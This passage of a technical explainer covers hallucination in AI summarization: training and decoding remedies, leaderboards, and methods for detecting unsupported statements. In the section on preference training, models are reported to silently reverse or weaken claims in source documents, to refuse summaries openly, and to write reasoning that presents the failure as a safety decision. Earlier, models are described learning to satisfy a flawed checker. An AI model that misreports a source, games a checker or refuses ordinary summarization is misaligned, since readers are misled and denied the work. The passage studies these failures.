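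−log σ( β · [ log *P*(*y*⁺|*x*)/*P*₀(*y*⁺|*x*) − log *P*(*y*⁻|*x*)/*P*₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ] )

Here *P* is the model in training, *P*₀ is a frozen copy from before the training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. At the start *P* and *P*₀ are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the penalty is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred summary while halving that of the rejected one, the penalty falls to 0.41. When the correct word is "approved", log loss treats "authorized" and "rejected" as equally wrong, but DPO can distinguish them if a rejected summary in the training data contains the word "rejected".

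*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) produced such pairs automatically. A language model replaced names and other details in a correct summary with false ones, then rewrote some sentences to include unsupported information. The altered version served as the rejected summary. The paper compares Qwen2.5 models trained on these pairs with Qwen2.5 models trained on the correct summaries alone. GPT-4o split the trained models' summaries into single statements and checked each against the source. The table gives the share of statements it found supported.

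| Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) | No further training | Trained on correct summaries | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 72% | 73% | 77% |
| 1.5 billion | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| 3 billion | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 96% | 96% |

Training on pairs helped the smallest model most. At 3 billion parameters and above, it brought no improvement beyond that from training on correct summaries. Size had a much larger effect than training. The 7-billion-parameter model without any further training was far more faithful than the smallest model with the best training. The researchers tested nothing larger, so the table doesn't show whether a bigger model would eliminate the last few per cent.

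Even a small error rate per statement can leave many summaries with an error. If 96% of statements are supported and errors are independent, a ten-statement summary has a 34% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.96¹⁰).

A model can also raise this score by writing less, since Lakara and colleagues found that shorter summaries tended to be more faithful. That doesn't seem to explain the smallest model's improvement, because its completeness rating also rose slightly, from 2.57 to 2.66 out of 5.

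The quality of the rejected summaries made a large difference. The smallest model reached 77% when they contained false names and a little unsupported material. It reached only 71% when they contained false names alone, which is worse than with no preference training. It also reached 71% when they contained false names and a lot of unsupported material. According to the researchers, when the two summaries differ too much in style, the model learns to imitate the style of the preferred one and learns less about whether the source supports it.

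Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program, such as an entailment checker, scores each summary the model writes, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Nobody has to write the wrong summaries in advance, but the model learns to write whatever the checker accepts, including summaries it accepts by mistake.

### Changing how the model chooses words

A program can also leave the trained model alone and intervene as it writes. As the experiments with BART showed, a network can write some words out of habit, with or without the article. To measure the habit, a program can run the model twice at each step, once with the source and once without, and score every candidate word *w* by

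score(*w*) = log *p*(*w* | source) − λ log *p*(*w*)

where *p*(*w*) is the probability without the source and λ sets the size of the discount. Take the article that describes Jung Lee as a French writer. Suppose the model gives "Korean" a probability of 0.5 with the article and 0.6 without it, and "French" 0.4 with the article and 0.05 without it. Ordinary greedy decoding writes "Korean". With λ = 0.5, the scores are

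- "Korean": ln 0.5 − 0.5 × ln 0.6 = −0.69 + 0.26 = −0.44
- "French": ln 0.4 − 0.5 × ln 0.05 = −0.92 + 1.50 = 0.58

and "French" wins. The article made "Korean" slightly less likely than it was already and "French" eight times as likely, and the score rewards that change.

The same discount can make the program choose the wrong word. Suppose the grammar requires "the", which has a probability of 0.9 with or without the source, and some rare word has a probability of 0.05 with the source and 0.001 without it. "The" scores −0.05 and the rare word scores 0.46, so the program writes the rare word. Van der Poel and colleagues, who proposed a score of this kind for summarization in 2022, avoid this error by applying the discount only where the model is unsure of the next word. On XSum, their method made hallucinated words less probable and left ROUGE scores about the same.

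Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, take the opposite approach and favour words from the source. A model gives every word a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Before the conversion, their program adds a bonus to each word that appears in the source. A bonus of 1 makes such a word about 2.7 times as likely relative to a word that gets no bonus. One version uses a fixed bonus. Another increases the bonus when the source strongly changes the model's prediction, and a third also favours source words that the model is attending to.

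The table compares the second version with two methods that discount habitual words, all applied to Llama 3 8B. The summary scores come from an automatic factuality checker. In the question-answering test, the researchers gave the model passages that contradicted what it had learned in training, and counted an answer as correct if it followed the passage.

| Method | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | XSum summaries | Correct answers from contradictory passages |
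|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed discount for habitual words | 94.6 | 45.8 | 58.5% |
| Discount that adapts to each case | 87.7 | 42.8 | 86.5% |
| Bonus for words in the source | 97.2 | 66.9 | 34.9% |

The bonus gave the best summaries and by far the worst answers. When a model strongly favors a wrong word, a moderate bonus for the right word may not be enough, and only lowering the wrong word's score helps. The adaptive discount did this best, but it gave worse summaries of ordinary news. The discount works better for documents that state something unusual and the bonus for routine ones, but the program has no advance information about which kind it is summarizing.

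A bonus for source words also rewards source words that are wrong for the sentence. In the vaccine passage, both 2019, the year of the approval, and 2014, the year of the outbreak, get the bonus. The method therefore makes extrinsic hallucinations less likely but does little to prevent intrinsic ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared the summaries from these methods only with each other, not with those from ordinary decoding, so the scores don't show how many errors any of the methods removes. In a sample of 100 summaries and 100 answers, GPT-4o still counted an average of 0.67 hallucinations per output with the most elaborate version of the bonus and 1.24 with the fixed discount. All of these methods need the model's raw scores, which the companies behind most chatbots don't give to users.

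### How much of the gain is just copying?

A program that favours words from the source will probably copy more, and copying alone could explain some of the improvement. Dreyer and colleagues studied this directly by making the same trained network reword more or less.

They first measured rewording by comparing the summary with its source. Four of the measure's five numbers are the shares of the summary's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in the source. The fifth is the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, as a share of the summary's length. The rewording score is 1 minus the harmonic mean of the five. In one of their examples, the source has the supreme court "reserved its verdict on a batch of pleas which have raised questions", and the summary replaces "verdict" with "decision" and "which"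 with "that". Thirteen of the summary's 15 words are in the source, but only 10 of 14 pairs, 7 of 13 triples and 4 of 12 four-word sequences are. If this sentence were the whole source, the score would be about 42%, although only two words changed. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half the words are new.

To control how much the summaries reworded the source, they multiplied the probability of a summary by 2^(−*n*²/*h*²) for every run of *n* words it copies. With *h* = 4, copying four words in a row halves the probability and copying eight divides it by 16. With *h* = 2, copying four is enough to divide it by 16. Inverting the penalty rewards copying. The training stays the same, so only the decoding can explain a difference.

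They applied this to BART networks trained on different datasets and collected 600 human judgements for each setting. For XSum, the judges saw the articles with their introductory sentences restored, so a summary could no longer fail just because it repeated a fact from the introduction.

| Decoding | CNN/Daily Mail: rewording | CNN/Daily Mail: consistent sentences | XSum: rewording | XSum: consistent sentences |
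|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying (*h* = 2) | 9.7% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 51.7% |
| No adjustment | 17.6% | 91.2% | 80.8% | 45.3% |
| Mild penalty for copying (*h* = 4) | 43.5% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 43.7% |
| Strong penalty for copying (*h* = 2) | 70.8% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 40.7% |

In both networks, more rewording meant more errors. One example shows how this happens. An article reports that the National Zoo's panda cub "made his debut Wednesday" in a five-minute live stream. Summaries with rewording scores of 46% and 67% repeated this correctly. At 80%, the summary still mentioned the debut, but it attached the day and the length of the stream to the cub's birth, saying that the cub was born on Wednesday and that the live-streamed birth lasted five minutes.

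But differences in copying leave much of the gap in consistency unexplained. With the strong penalty, the CNN/Daily Mail network reworded almost as much as the XSum network did with its reward for copying, yet 77% of its sentences were consistent, compared with 52% of the XSum network's. From the trend in each network's results, the researchers estimated that at 50% rewording, the rates would be 84.4% for the CNN/Daily Mail network and 56.7% for the XSum network. Different systems summarizing the same articles show similar gaps. BART and BottomUp, a system that limits copying to fragments it has selected from the article, both had rewording scores of about 17%, but 91.2% of BART's sentences were consistent, compared with 67.3% of BottomUp's.

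The training data accounts for at least part of these differences. The researchers trained two networks on the same news articles and editors' summaries, but cut the articles to 800 words for one network and to 500 for the other. The shorter cut removed more of the facts that the editors had used. The network trained on the shorter articles was less accurate at every level of rewording. At the 50% level, an estimated 64.4% of its sentences were consistent, against 68.9% for the other network. This supports the idea that networks learn to invent details when the summaries they train on contain facts that the source lacks.

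A remedy can produce a real improvement, but a higher faithfulness score doesn't prove that it has. Summaries have to be compared at the same level of rewording, using human judgement or a good checker, because ROUGE barely reflects the loss of accuracy. On CNN/Daily Mail, the mild penalty raised ROUGE-L from 41.0 to 41.5, while the share of consistent sentences fell by four points. People who rated the summaries on that dataset for informativeness and coherence also preferred the reworded ones. A developer relying on either ROUGE-L or these ratings would have chosen the less accurate setting.

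Dreyer and colleagues propose a combined score that gives factuality twice the weight of rewording, so that systems cannot get the best score by copying everything. BART scores higher than the pointer-generator on this measure. The weighting makes sense for research on paraphrasing, but a person reading a contract gains nothing from rewording in itself and would not accept one more error for it.

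### Where current models stand

The best-known running count of hallucinations in summaries comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for building AI systems that work from documents. Vectara asks each language model to summarize a set of articles using only what they contain. Its own detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for agreement with the article. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes articles the model declines to summarize, so Vectara also publishes how often each model answers.

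The 1 November version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) listed a hallucination rate of 3.0% for GPT-4 and 3.5% for GPT-3.5. Size made little difference among the Llama 2 models, with rates of 5.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 5.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model. By August 2025, the lowest rates on the leaderboard ranged from 0.6% to 1.1%. Vectara had changed its detector in the meantime, so part of the apparent progress may come from the change in scoring.

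The best models scored so close together that the test could no longer distinguish them, and Vectara replaced it in 2025. The new test uses over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, instead of 1,000 short documents, and the company classes about half of the articles as highly complex. They cover law, medicine, finance and technology as well as news, and one is a passage from a technical manual on how a chip selects its boot mode. The instruction is also stricter, forbidding the model to infer anything and limiting the summary to 20% of the article's length.

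Error rates rose sharply. At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. These models date from 2025 and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the figures don't show how the best models perform today.

They don't show that models got worse, because the articles and the instruction both changed. Vectara counts the share of summaries that contain an error, so longer articles raise the rate even if a model makes no more mistakes per sentence. Suppose one statement in 500 is wrong. A summary with 10 statements then has a 2% chance of containing an error, but one with 100 statements has an 18% chance. Vectara did find higher rates for longer articles and for more complex ones.

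The new ranking suggests that more capable models aren't always more faithful. Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, did better than the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro on the same articles with the same instruction. Vectara doesn't establish why. In the Qwen2.5 tests, larger models were clearly more faithful, but those models were all small. Beyond a certain size, other differences between models seem to matter more than size.

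All of these rates depend on a detector that Vectara built and sells, along with a tool for correcting hallucinations, so the company has an interest in showing that the problem persists. Any systematic error in the detector also affects the whole ranking. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates from another leaderboard, where a language model does the judging with the help of annotated examples, ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.9%. That leaderboard includes other tasks besides summarization, so its rates are not directly comparable with Vectara's. The only finding common to both is that the models of 2025 still added or changed facts often enough for a reader to meet such errors regularly.

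### When preference training overrides the source

Leaderboards mostly use documents that don't contradict what a model has learned. *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, a study from October 2026, tests how models summarize documents that do. A faithful summary should still report the document's claims, with a separate note of disagreement if necessary.

The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair have the same structure and style and differ only in their central claim. One version's claim agrees with what models generally treat as true, and the other's conflicts with it. For instance, one might report that a treatment works and the other that it doesn't. Each document presents its claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions, so nothing else in the text gives a reason to doubt it. The documents average 264 words and cover topics such as health misinformation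 and social bias, where safety training is strongest, as well as altered facts, mathematics and matters of opinion.

The researchers had 22 models summarize the documents. Some of the models were checkpoints, copies of the same model saved after different stages of training. Another language model sorted the summaries into eight types. The two faithful types report the claim plainly, with or without a separate disclaimer. The unfaithful types include refusing, weakening "confirmed" to "claims", adding a word like "falsely", and reversing the claim without telling the reader.

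All the models were less faithful to documents that contradicted their own answers. The gap between the two versions ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was close to zero on matters of opinion, where a model has no settled answer. Since the wording around the claim was the same in both versions, difficulty with reading or summarizing cannot explain the gap.

Larger models often had larger gaps. In the Llama 3.1 family, the gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. A larger model has probably learned facts more firmly and may detect a conflicting claim more reliably.

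The clearest changes appeared between stages of training. Tulu-3 70B is an open model whose developers published its checkpoints. The table shows how it summarized conflicting documents on safety topics, first after training on example answers and then after DPO.

| Summaries by Tulu-3 70B | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90.9% | 36.3% |
| Claim silently reversed | 6.2% | 46.9% |
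| Claim weakened ("claims" for "confirmed") | 2.3% | 4.9% |

DPO, the same method that made the small Qwen models more faithful, strengthens whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. In *TrueBrief*, the difference was whether the source supported the answer. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* suggests that in ordinary preference data, raters or programs reject an accurate summary of a harmful claim because it looks harmful, and the model learns to avoid repeating the claim.

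They tested this in two ways. First, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the Tulu-3 data, with and without its safety examples. Leaving these out made the model 7.5 points more faithful on safety topics after DPO, but shrank the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, so most of the gap has other causes. Second, they rebuilt the preference pairs so that a faithful summary of a conflicting document was the preferred one, and repeated the DPO stage. The choice of pairs clearly matters, since this halved the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points, but even pairs designed for the purpose did not eliminate it.

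Other models failed in more visible ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, 32.3 points, and was faithful to 66.7% of the conflicting documents. But its most common failure on safety topics was an open refusal, in 46.6% of cases, and it silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Readers can see a refusal and turn to the document, but they have no reason to check a reversed claim. The overall gap counts both equally, so it is a poor measure of how often a model misleads readers.

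#### Instructions and reasoning

Telling models to be faithful helped less than might be expected. When the researchers put an explicit instruction at the start of the prompt for 15 models, the median improvement was 8.8 points, but five models got worse. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B had often reported the claim accurately and added a disclaimer. The instruction ruled out disclaimers by forbidding the model to add its own knowledge or opinions, and the model's faithfulness on social topics in the safety group fell by 26.3 points.

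Several of the larger models also did worse when asked to reason before summarizing. Llama 3.1 70B's gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 10.3% of the conflicting documents, often because it treated them as fiction or satire. It treated many documents with correct claims the same way, and was faithful to 42.4% of those. Its written reasoning often included arguments that the source was misinformation, so a person checking it might see a responsible safety decision and miss that the model had not done the task.

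The researchers also asked the models to give the document's conclusion in nearly its original words. This format produced the smallest gaps for most of the open models, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gap rose to 45.4 points, the largest in the study. Asking a language model to quote a passage is less safe than having a program copy it, because the model still generates every word and can change the words or decline to quote them.

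#### How far the results apply to real documents

The researchers designed these documents to provoke a conflict, and few real ones state a falsehood so confidently in the language of a scientific institution. So they also gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. With a simple request for a summary, between 37.2% and 45.7% of the results were unfaithful. Silent reversal almost disappeared, occurring in two of 4,592 responses across both kinds of prompt. Most of the unfaithful summaries weakened the claim, reporting that the post suggested something it had stated as fact.

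The real posts are better evidence of how often reversals happen in practice, while the constructed documents better show what preference training can do to a model. Formal documents are more like the constructed ones than like the posts. For example, an expert report that relies on a discredited theory may state it with complete confidence, and a lawyer answering the report needs to know exactly what it says. The study did not test such reports, and its 22 models did not include the newest ones of late 2026.

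## How can a program detect an unsupported statement?

Researchers have built detectors, programs that check a summary against its source, because even good summarizers write statements that the source does not support. A detector usually gives a score to the whole summary or to each sentence, and flags anything below a chosen threshold. Unlike ROUGE, it needs no reference summary, so it can check a summary of a document that nobody has summarized before.

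Some detectors estimate whether the source entails the summary. Others generate questions and compare the answers found in the two texts. A third kind asks a language model for a verdict, and a fourth uses the internal values of the network that wrote the summary. A toy example from *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) helps show the differences. The source reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The summary reads "The Knicks beat the Bucks."

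### Entailment

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates three probabilities: that the first supports the second, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. The program compares the summary with each source sentence and uses the highest probability of support as the summary's score. In the basketball example, the first source sentence has a 0.03 probability of supporting the summary and a 0.90 probability of contradicting it. "The fans were excited" is irrelevant but has a slightly higher probability of support, so the score is 0.08 and the program flags the summary. The score doesn't show that "the Bucks" is the mistake, or that the source contradicts the summary rather than merely failing to support it.

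Entailment models usually learn from pairs of single sentences, and early attempts to use them on whole articles failed. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tested one on 503 sentences from machine summaries of news. It scored 51.5% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct sentences accepted and the share of wrong sentences rejected. Guessing would score 50%.

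Their own detector, FactCC, learns from artificial errors. A program picks a sentence from a news article, translates it into another language and back, and labels the paraphrase correct. It then makes wrong versions by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing "not". This produced about a million training examples without human labelling. The trained model takes the whole article and one summary sentence as input, and its balanced accuracy on the 503 sentences was 74.2%.

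FactCC is fast, but it mainly detects the kinds of error it was trained on. Most of its mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are hard to generate by rule as training examples. It also checks each summary sentence alone, so it cannot detect when "he" refers to the wrong person in the previous sentence. One version highlights the passages in the article that are relevant to its decision. People checking summaries took 178 seconds on average with these highlights and 225 without them.

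Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, argued that entailment models had failed because the texts were too long. In their example, a model that read a whole document and its three-sentence summary gave a 0.91 probability of support, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence. Their method compares single sentences instead:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
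2. Compute the probability that each source sentence entails each summary sentence.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest of these probabilities.
4. Average the results over the summary.

Suppose a summary of the earlier vaccine passage has two sentences, "Scientists had to sequence the DNA of Ebola" and "The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019". The second is false. The scores below are invented.

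| Source sentence | "Scientists had to sequence the DNA" | "The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine" |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Scientists had to sequence the DNA of Ebola and run trials | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| A COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| **Highest score** | **0.92** | **0.20** |

The summary's score is the average, (0.92 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.56, so it passes if the threshold is 0.5. The minimum, 0.20, reveals the false sentence. Averaging hides a false sentence more as summaries get longer. With nine sentences at 0.92 and one at 0.20, the average is 0.85. An average is reasonable for ranking summarizers, but someone looking for errors needs the score of each sentence. If the minimum is used instead, one mistakenly low score is enough to flag a faithful summary.

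Keeping only the highest score in step 3 is also risky, because one mistakenly high score can make a false sentence look supported. A second version of SummaC therefore uses all of each summary sentence's scores. It sorts them into 50 bins and learns how much weight to give each bin. This raised the average balanced accuracy on six datasets from 72.1% to 74.4%.

Neither version of SummaC works well on summary sentences that combine facts from different source sentences. "The fans were excited and the Knicks beat the Rockets" is faithful to the basketball story, but neither source sentence supports it alone, so SummaC may flag it. AlignScore, a 2023 detector, compares summary sentences with longer pieces of the source. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, takes each summary sentence's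 highest score against any chunk, and averages those scores. AlignScore's training data comes from seven tasks, including entailment, paraphrase and question answering.

Longer chunks help only when the relevant facts are close together. In the earlier example, page 40 of a contract limits a promise made on page 2. A summary that omits the limit will score well against the chunk from page 2, and the chunk from page 40 cannot lower that score because the program keeps only the highest one.

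*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) focuses its training on sentences that contain several facts. GPT-4 wrote much of the training data. For each fact in a statement, it wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined, such as "The Knicks won on Friday" and "Friday's game was in Houston" for "The Knicks won in Houston". GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the pairs, which supports the statement, and other documents that each leave out one sentence, which generally don't. To tell these documents apart, the model has to check every fact and combine evidence.

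The largest of the original MiniCheck models has 770 million parameters and was trained on 35,000 examples, compared with 4.7 million for AlignScore. Tang and colleagues tested both on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets in which people had checked mostly machine-written statements against documents. MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% and AlignScore 70.4%. MiniCheck gives only a score for the whole sentence, so a user still has to find the wrong part. The datasets didn't require it to combine evidence from distant parts of a document.

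### Questions and answers

A question-answering detector turns the summary into a quiz. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced one called QAGS, which works in three steps:

1. The program picks out names and other noun phrases in the summary, and a language model writes questions that have these phrases as answers.
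2. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
3. The program measures how many words the two answers share and averages this over all the questions, usually 20.

In one example, a rugby report says that Joel Moon scored his first try of the season and that Ryan Hall went to the sin-bin for the first time in his career. The summary credits the try to Kevin Sinfield and says that Hall "was sent to Leeds Rhino".

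| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Kevin Sinfield | Joel Moon |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | Ryan Hall | No answer |
| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches |

If these were the only questions, the score would be (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.33. The answers also show a reader where the errors are. The answers in the last row match, but the question is flawed because both texts describe a run of six matches without defeat, which may include draws.

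*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) simplified the procedure. Its program blanks out a phrase in a summary sentence and turns the rest into a question. The missing phrase is the expected answer, so the program only has to answer the question from the source. In the basketball example, blanking out "the Bucks" produces the question "Who did the Knicks beat?", and the answer from the source is "the Rockets". Fabbri and colleagues' comparison of the two answers gives a low score of 0.20. This detector also catches the false sentence and, unlike the entailment score, identifies the wrong team and supplies the right one.

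A question-answering check can do worse when the verb is wrong. If the summary read "The Knicks lost to the Rockets", the question might be "Who did the Knicks lose to?" The model might still answer "the Rockets", the only other team in the source, and the false sentence would pass. Maynez and colleagues found such cases in real summaries. According to one summary, a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The program generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer was "coal" in both the summary and the source.

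Fabbri and colleagues replaced the parts of such a detector one at a time to see which mattered. The best combination, QAFactEval, had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on their validation data. Accuracy fell to 66.4% when the questions were only about names, because summaries contained only three names on average but more than ten noun phrases. Swapping the question-answering model changed accuracy by less than two points. Checking whether each question could be answered mattered much more. QAFactEval discards questions that cannot be answered from the summary and gives a score of zero to those that cannot be answered from the source. Without these two rules, its accuracy was 67.4%.

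The second rule should catch "Who did the Knicks lose to?", since the source reports no defeat. But it can also penalize faithful summaries. One article says the band Twisted Sister will perform two shows, and its summary says "The band will perform two shows." The model wrongly classified "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable from the article, so the sentence scored zero.

Most detectors check only what the summary contains, so they miss omissions. QuestEval, another question-answering method, also writes questions about the source and tries to answer them from the summary, which can reveal missing information. Fabbri and colleagues left this step out because a low score could then mean either that the summary is false or only that it is short.

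QuestEval and FEQA are slow because they write and answer many questions. Laban and colleagues found that, on the same graphics processor, QuestEval processed 23 documents a minute and FEQA 34, compared with about 430 for SummaC and 13,900 for FactCC.

### From the 2020 comparison to later results

Maynez and colleagues' early comparison on XSum suggested that question answering was hardly worth this extra work. The table adds the other automatic scores they tested to the figures for entailment and ROUGE-1 given earlier.

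| Score | Rank correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 |
| BERTScore, which compares word meanings with the reference | 0.190 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.162 |
| Question answering | 0.044 |

Maynez and colleagues suspected that errors had accumulated in the question-answering method. Its question generator was trained on human-written text but applied to machine summaries, and it copied their hallucinations into the questions. A one-sentence summary of a whole article can also be false even if the source and the summary give the same answer to a question about one detail.

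A correlation of 0.431 is moderate, but it was high enough to be useful. For each article, the researchers took summaries from four systems and kept the one with the highest entailment score. Of the summaries chosen this way, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. The researchers also warned that the score is easy to game, because a sentence copied from the source always passes.

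Some other results from 2020 were better for question answering. Wang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.55 between QAGS and human judgements on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-2. On XSum, the correlation for QAGS was only 0.17. (These are linear correlations, so they aren't directly comparable with the rank correlations in the table.) The choice of dataset therefore explains part of the poor result in 2020.

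The lead then changed twice. In November 2021, SummaC put entailment ahead with a score of 74.4%, against 69.4% for QuestEval on the same six datasets. A month later, QAFactEval scored 77.8% on a slightly corrected version of those datasets, against 75.7% for the best pure entailment method. A combination of QAFactEval and SummaC, tuned on human-labelled summaries, scored 79.5%, which suggests that the two methods catch partly different errors.

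These changes show that the quality of a detector's parts can matter more than the family it belongs to. Rewording remained a problem for both families. On the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated, QAFactEval scored only 63.1%, and the best method, which uses an entailment model to compare words, scored 68.8%.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can also check the summary. The prompt contains the source, the summary and an instruction to decide whether the source supports every statement. The model can output a yes or no, a score, or a list of unsupported passages. In the basketball example, it has to detect that the source names the Rockets, and it can include this explanation in its output. It can also check verbs and combine sentences without a separate procedure for each.

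Using a general model such as GPT-4 to check statements requires no special training, but it costs more than using a small specialized model such as MiniCheck. On LLM-AggreFact, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 75.3%, less than a percentage point above MiniCheck. Checking the roughly 13,000 statements cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck. Prices have changed since 2024, but the small model's cost advantage matters to anyone who checks every sentence of every summary.

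#### Splitting a sentence into claims

A sentence can be mostly right, and many detectors therefore split it into single claims first. Tang and colleagues give an example from an interview about airlines. The interviewer says that airlines will blame weather and labor problems. The expert accepts weather as an excuse but replies that labor is within the airlines' control. The summary says that some airlines consider both beyond their control, "but experts disagree". A language model can split this sentence into four claims:

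1. Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control.
2. Some airlines argue that labor problems are beyond their control.
3. Experts disagree that weather is beyond the airlines' control.
4. Experts disagree that labor problems are beyond the airlines' control.

The detector checks each claim separately and accepts the sentence only if the source supports all four. Here it should reject the claim that experts disagree about the weather, so a reader knows which part to correct.

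Splitting sentences into claims does not reliably make the verdicts more accurate. In tests by Tang and colleagues, it raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled the cost to $212. AlignScore gained 1.1 points, but the best MiniCheck model lost 1.4 and the trained version of SummaC lost 3.3. Accuracy may fall because every extra claim gives the detector another chance to reject something true, and one rejection is enough to flag the sentence. Long texts also require many checks, since biographies of only 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 claims each.

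Careless splitting can change the meaning as well. If "The buyer may cancel if delivery is late" becomes "The buyer may cancel", the condition is lost and the verdict no longer applies to the original sentence. Pronouns cause a similar problem, because "He resigned in May" means little on its own. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite such sentences to make sense without context. The rewriting changed 11% to 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, but did not affect GPT-4's average accuracy as a detector.

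#### Reasoning and examples

Letting the judge reason before it answers has a clearer benefit. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) asked language models to mark the exact words that a source did not support. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of marked words that are unsupported with the share of unsupported words that the model marks, and has a maximum of 1. Reasoning raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 0.30 to 0.44, and that of GPT-5-mini from 0.43 to 0.50. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) instead guides the judge with hallucinations that people have already marked, and reports a substantial improvement.

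GPT-5-mini still marked nothing in about a quarter of the passages that human annotators had labelled as hallucinations. Huang and Lane attribute many of these cases to annotator mistakes. In most of the others, the summary went only slightly beyond the source, by overgeneralizing or adding a small unsupported detail.

### Signals inside the summarizer

The detectors described so far use only the finished text. The calculations that a network makes while writing a summary may also show when it was not relying on the source. The simplest such signal is the average log probability that the network assigned to the words it wrote, since a low value suggests that it was uncertain.

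CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, used much more of this record. They had Llama 2 13B summarize news articles, and annotators marked the shortest passages that would have to change to make each summary faithful. For every word, the researchers then took a hidden state **h**, the vector that one layer of the network computes, and trained a small classifier called a probe:

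*P*(hallucination) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

The weights **w** and the number *b* come from training on the annotated summaries, and σ again turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. A stronger probe uses a weighted average of the hidden states of all the words so far. The best version combines such probes from every layer.

The researchers compared it with detectors from the other three families on the same task, deciding whether a news summary contained any hallucination. F1 here is calculated over whole summaries rather than words.

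| Detector | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined probes | Internal signals | 0.75 |
| SummaC, first version | Entailment | 0.68 |
| Average log probability | Internal signals | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model as judge | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 with claim splitting | Language model as judge | 0.61 |
| QuestEval | Question answering | 0.61 |
| One expert annotator | Human | 0.55 |
| FactCC | Entailment | 0.51 |
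| FEQA | Question answering | 0.44 |
| Random flags at the best rate | None | 0.43 |

The probes had an advantage because they were trained on about 3,300 summaries with the same kind of labels as the test. The researchers mostly used the other detectors as they were, adjusting only their thresholds. The language-model judge is also old. Still, the comparison shows that hidden states contain useful information about hallucination. A probe on the fourth layer already reached 95% of the best performance.

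The probes did not transfer well. When the researchers tested the combined probes on summaries into which people had deliberately inserted errors, F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.17. Probes trained on one task, such as dialogue, also did poorly on others. A firm that wanted to check contract summaries this way would probably have to label its own examples first.

Lookback Lens, which Chuang and colleagues published in 2024, uses attention instead of hidden states. A language model contains many attention heads, and each spreads its own weights over the source and the words written so far. For each head and each new word, the program computes

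lookback ratio = *A*(source) / [*A*(source) + *A*(summary)]

where *A*(source) is the average weight on a source token and *A*(summary) the average weight on a token of the summary so far. If these are 0.003 and 0.001, the ratio is 0.75. A classifier trained on labelled examples combines the ratios from all the heads. A low ratio can indicate that the model is continuing its own text rather than drawing on the source.

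But a model can attend closely to the source and still combine its details wrongly, as in "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". CH-Wang and colleagues found a similar limit. Their probes detected extrinsic hallucinations more easily than intrinsic ones at every layer.

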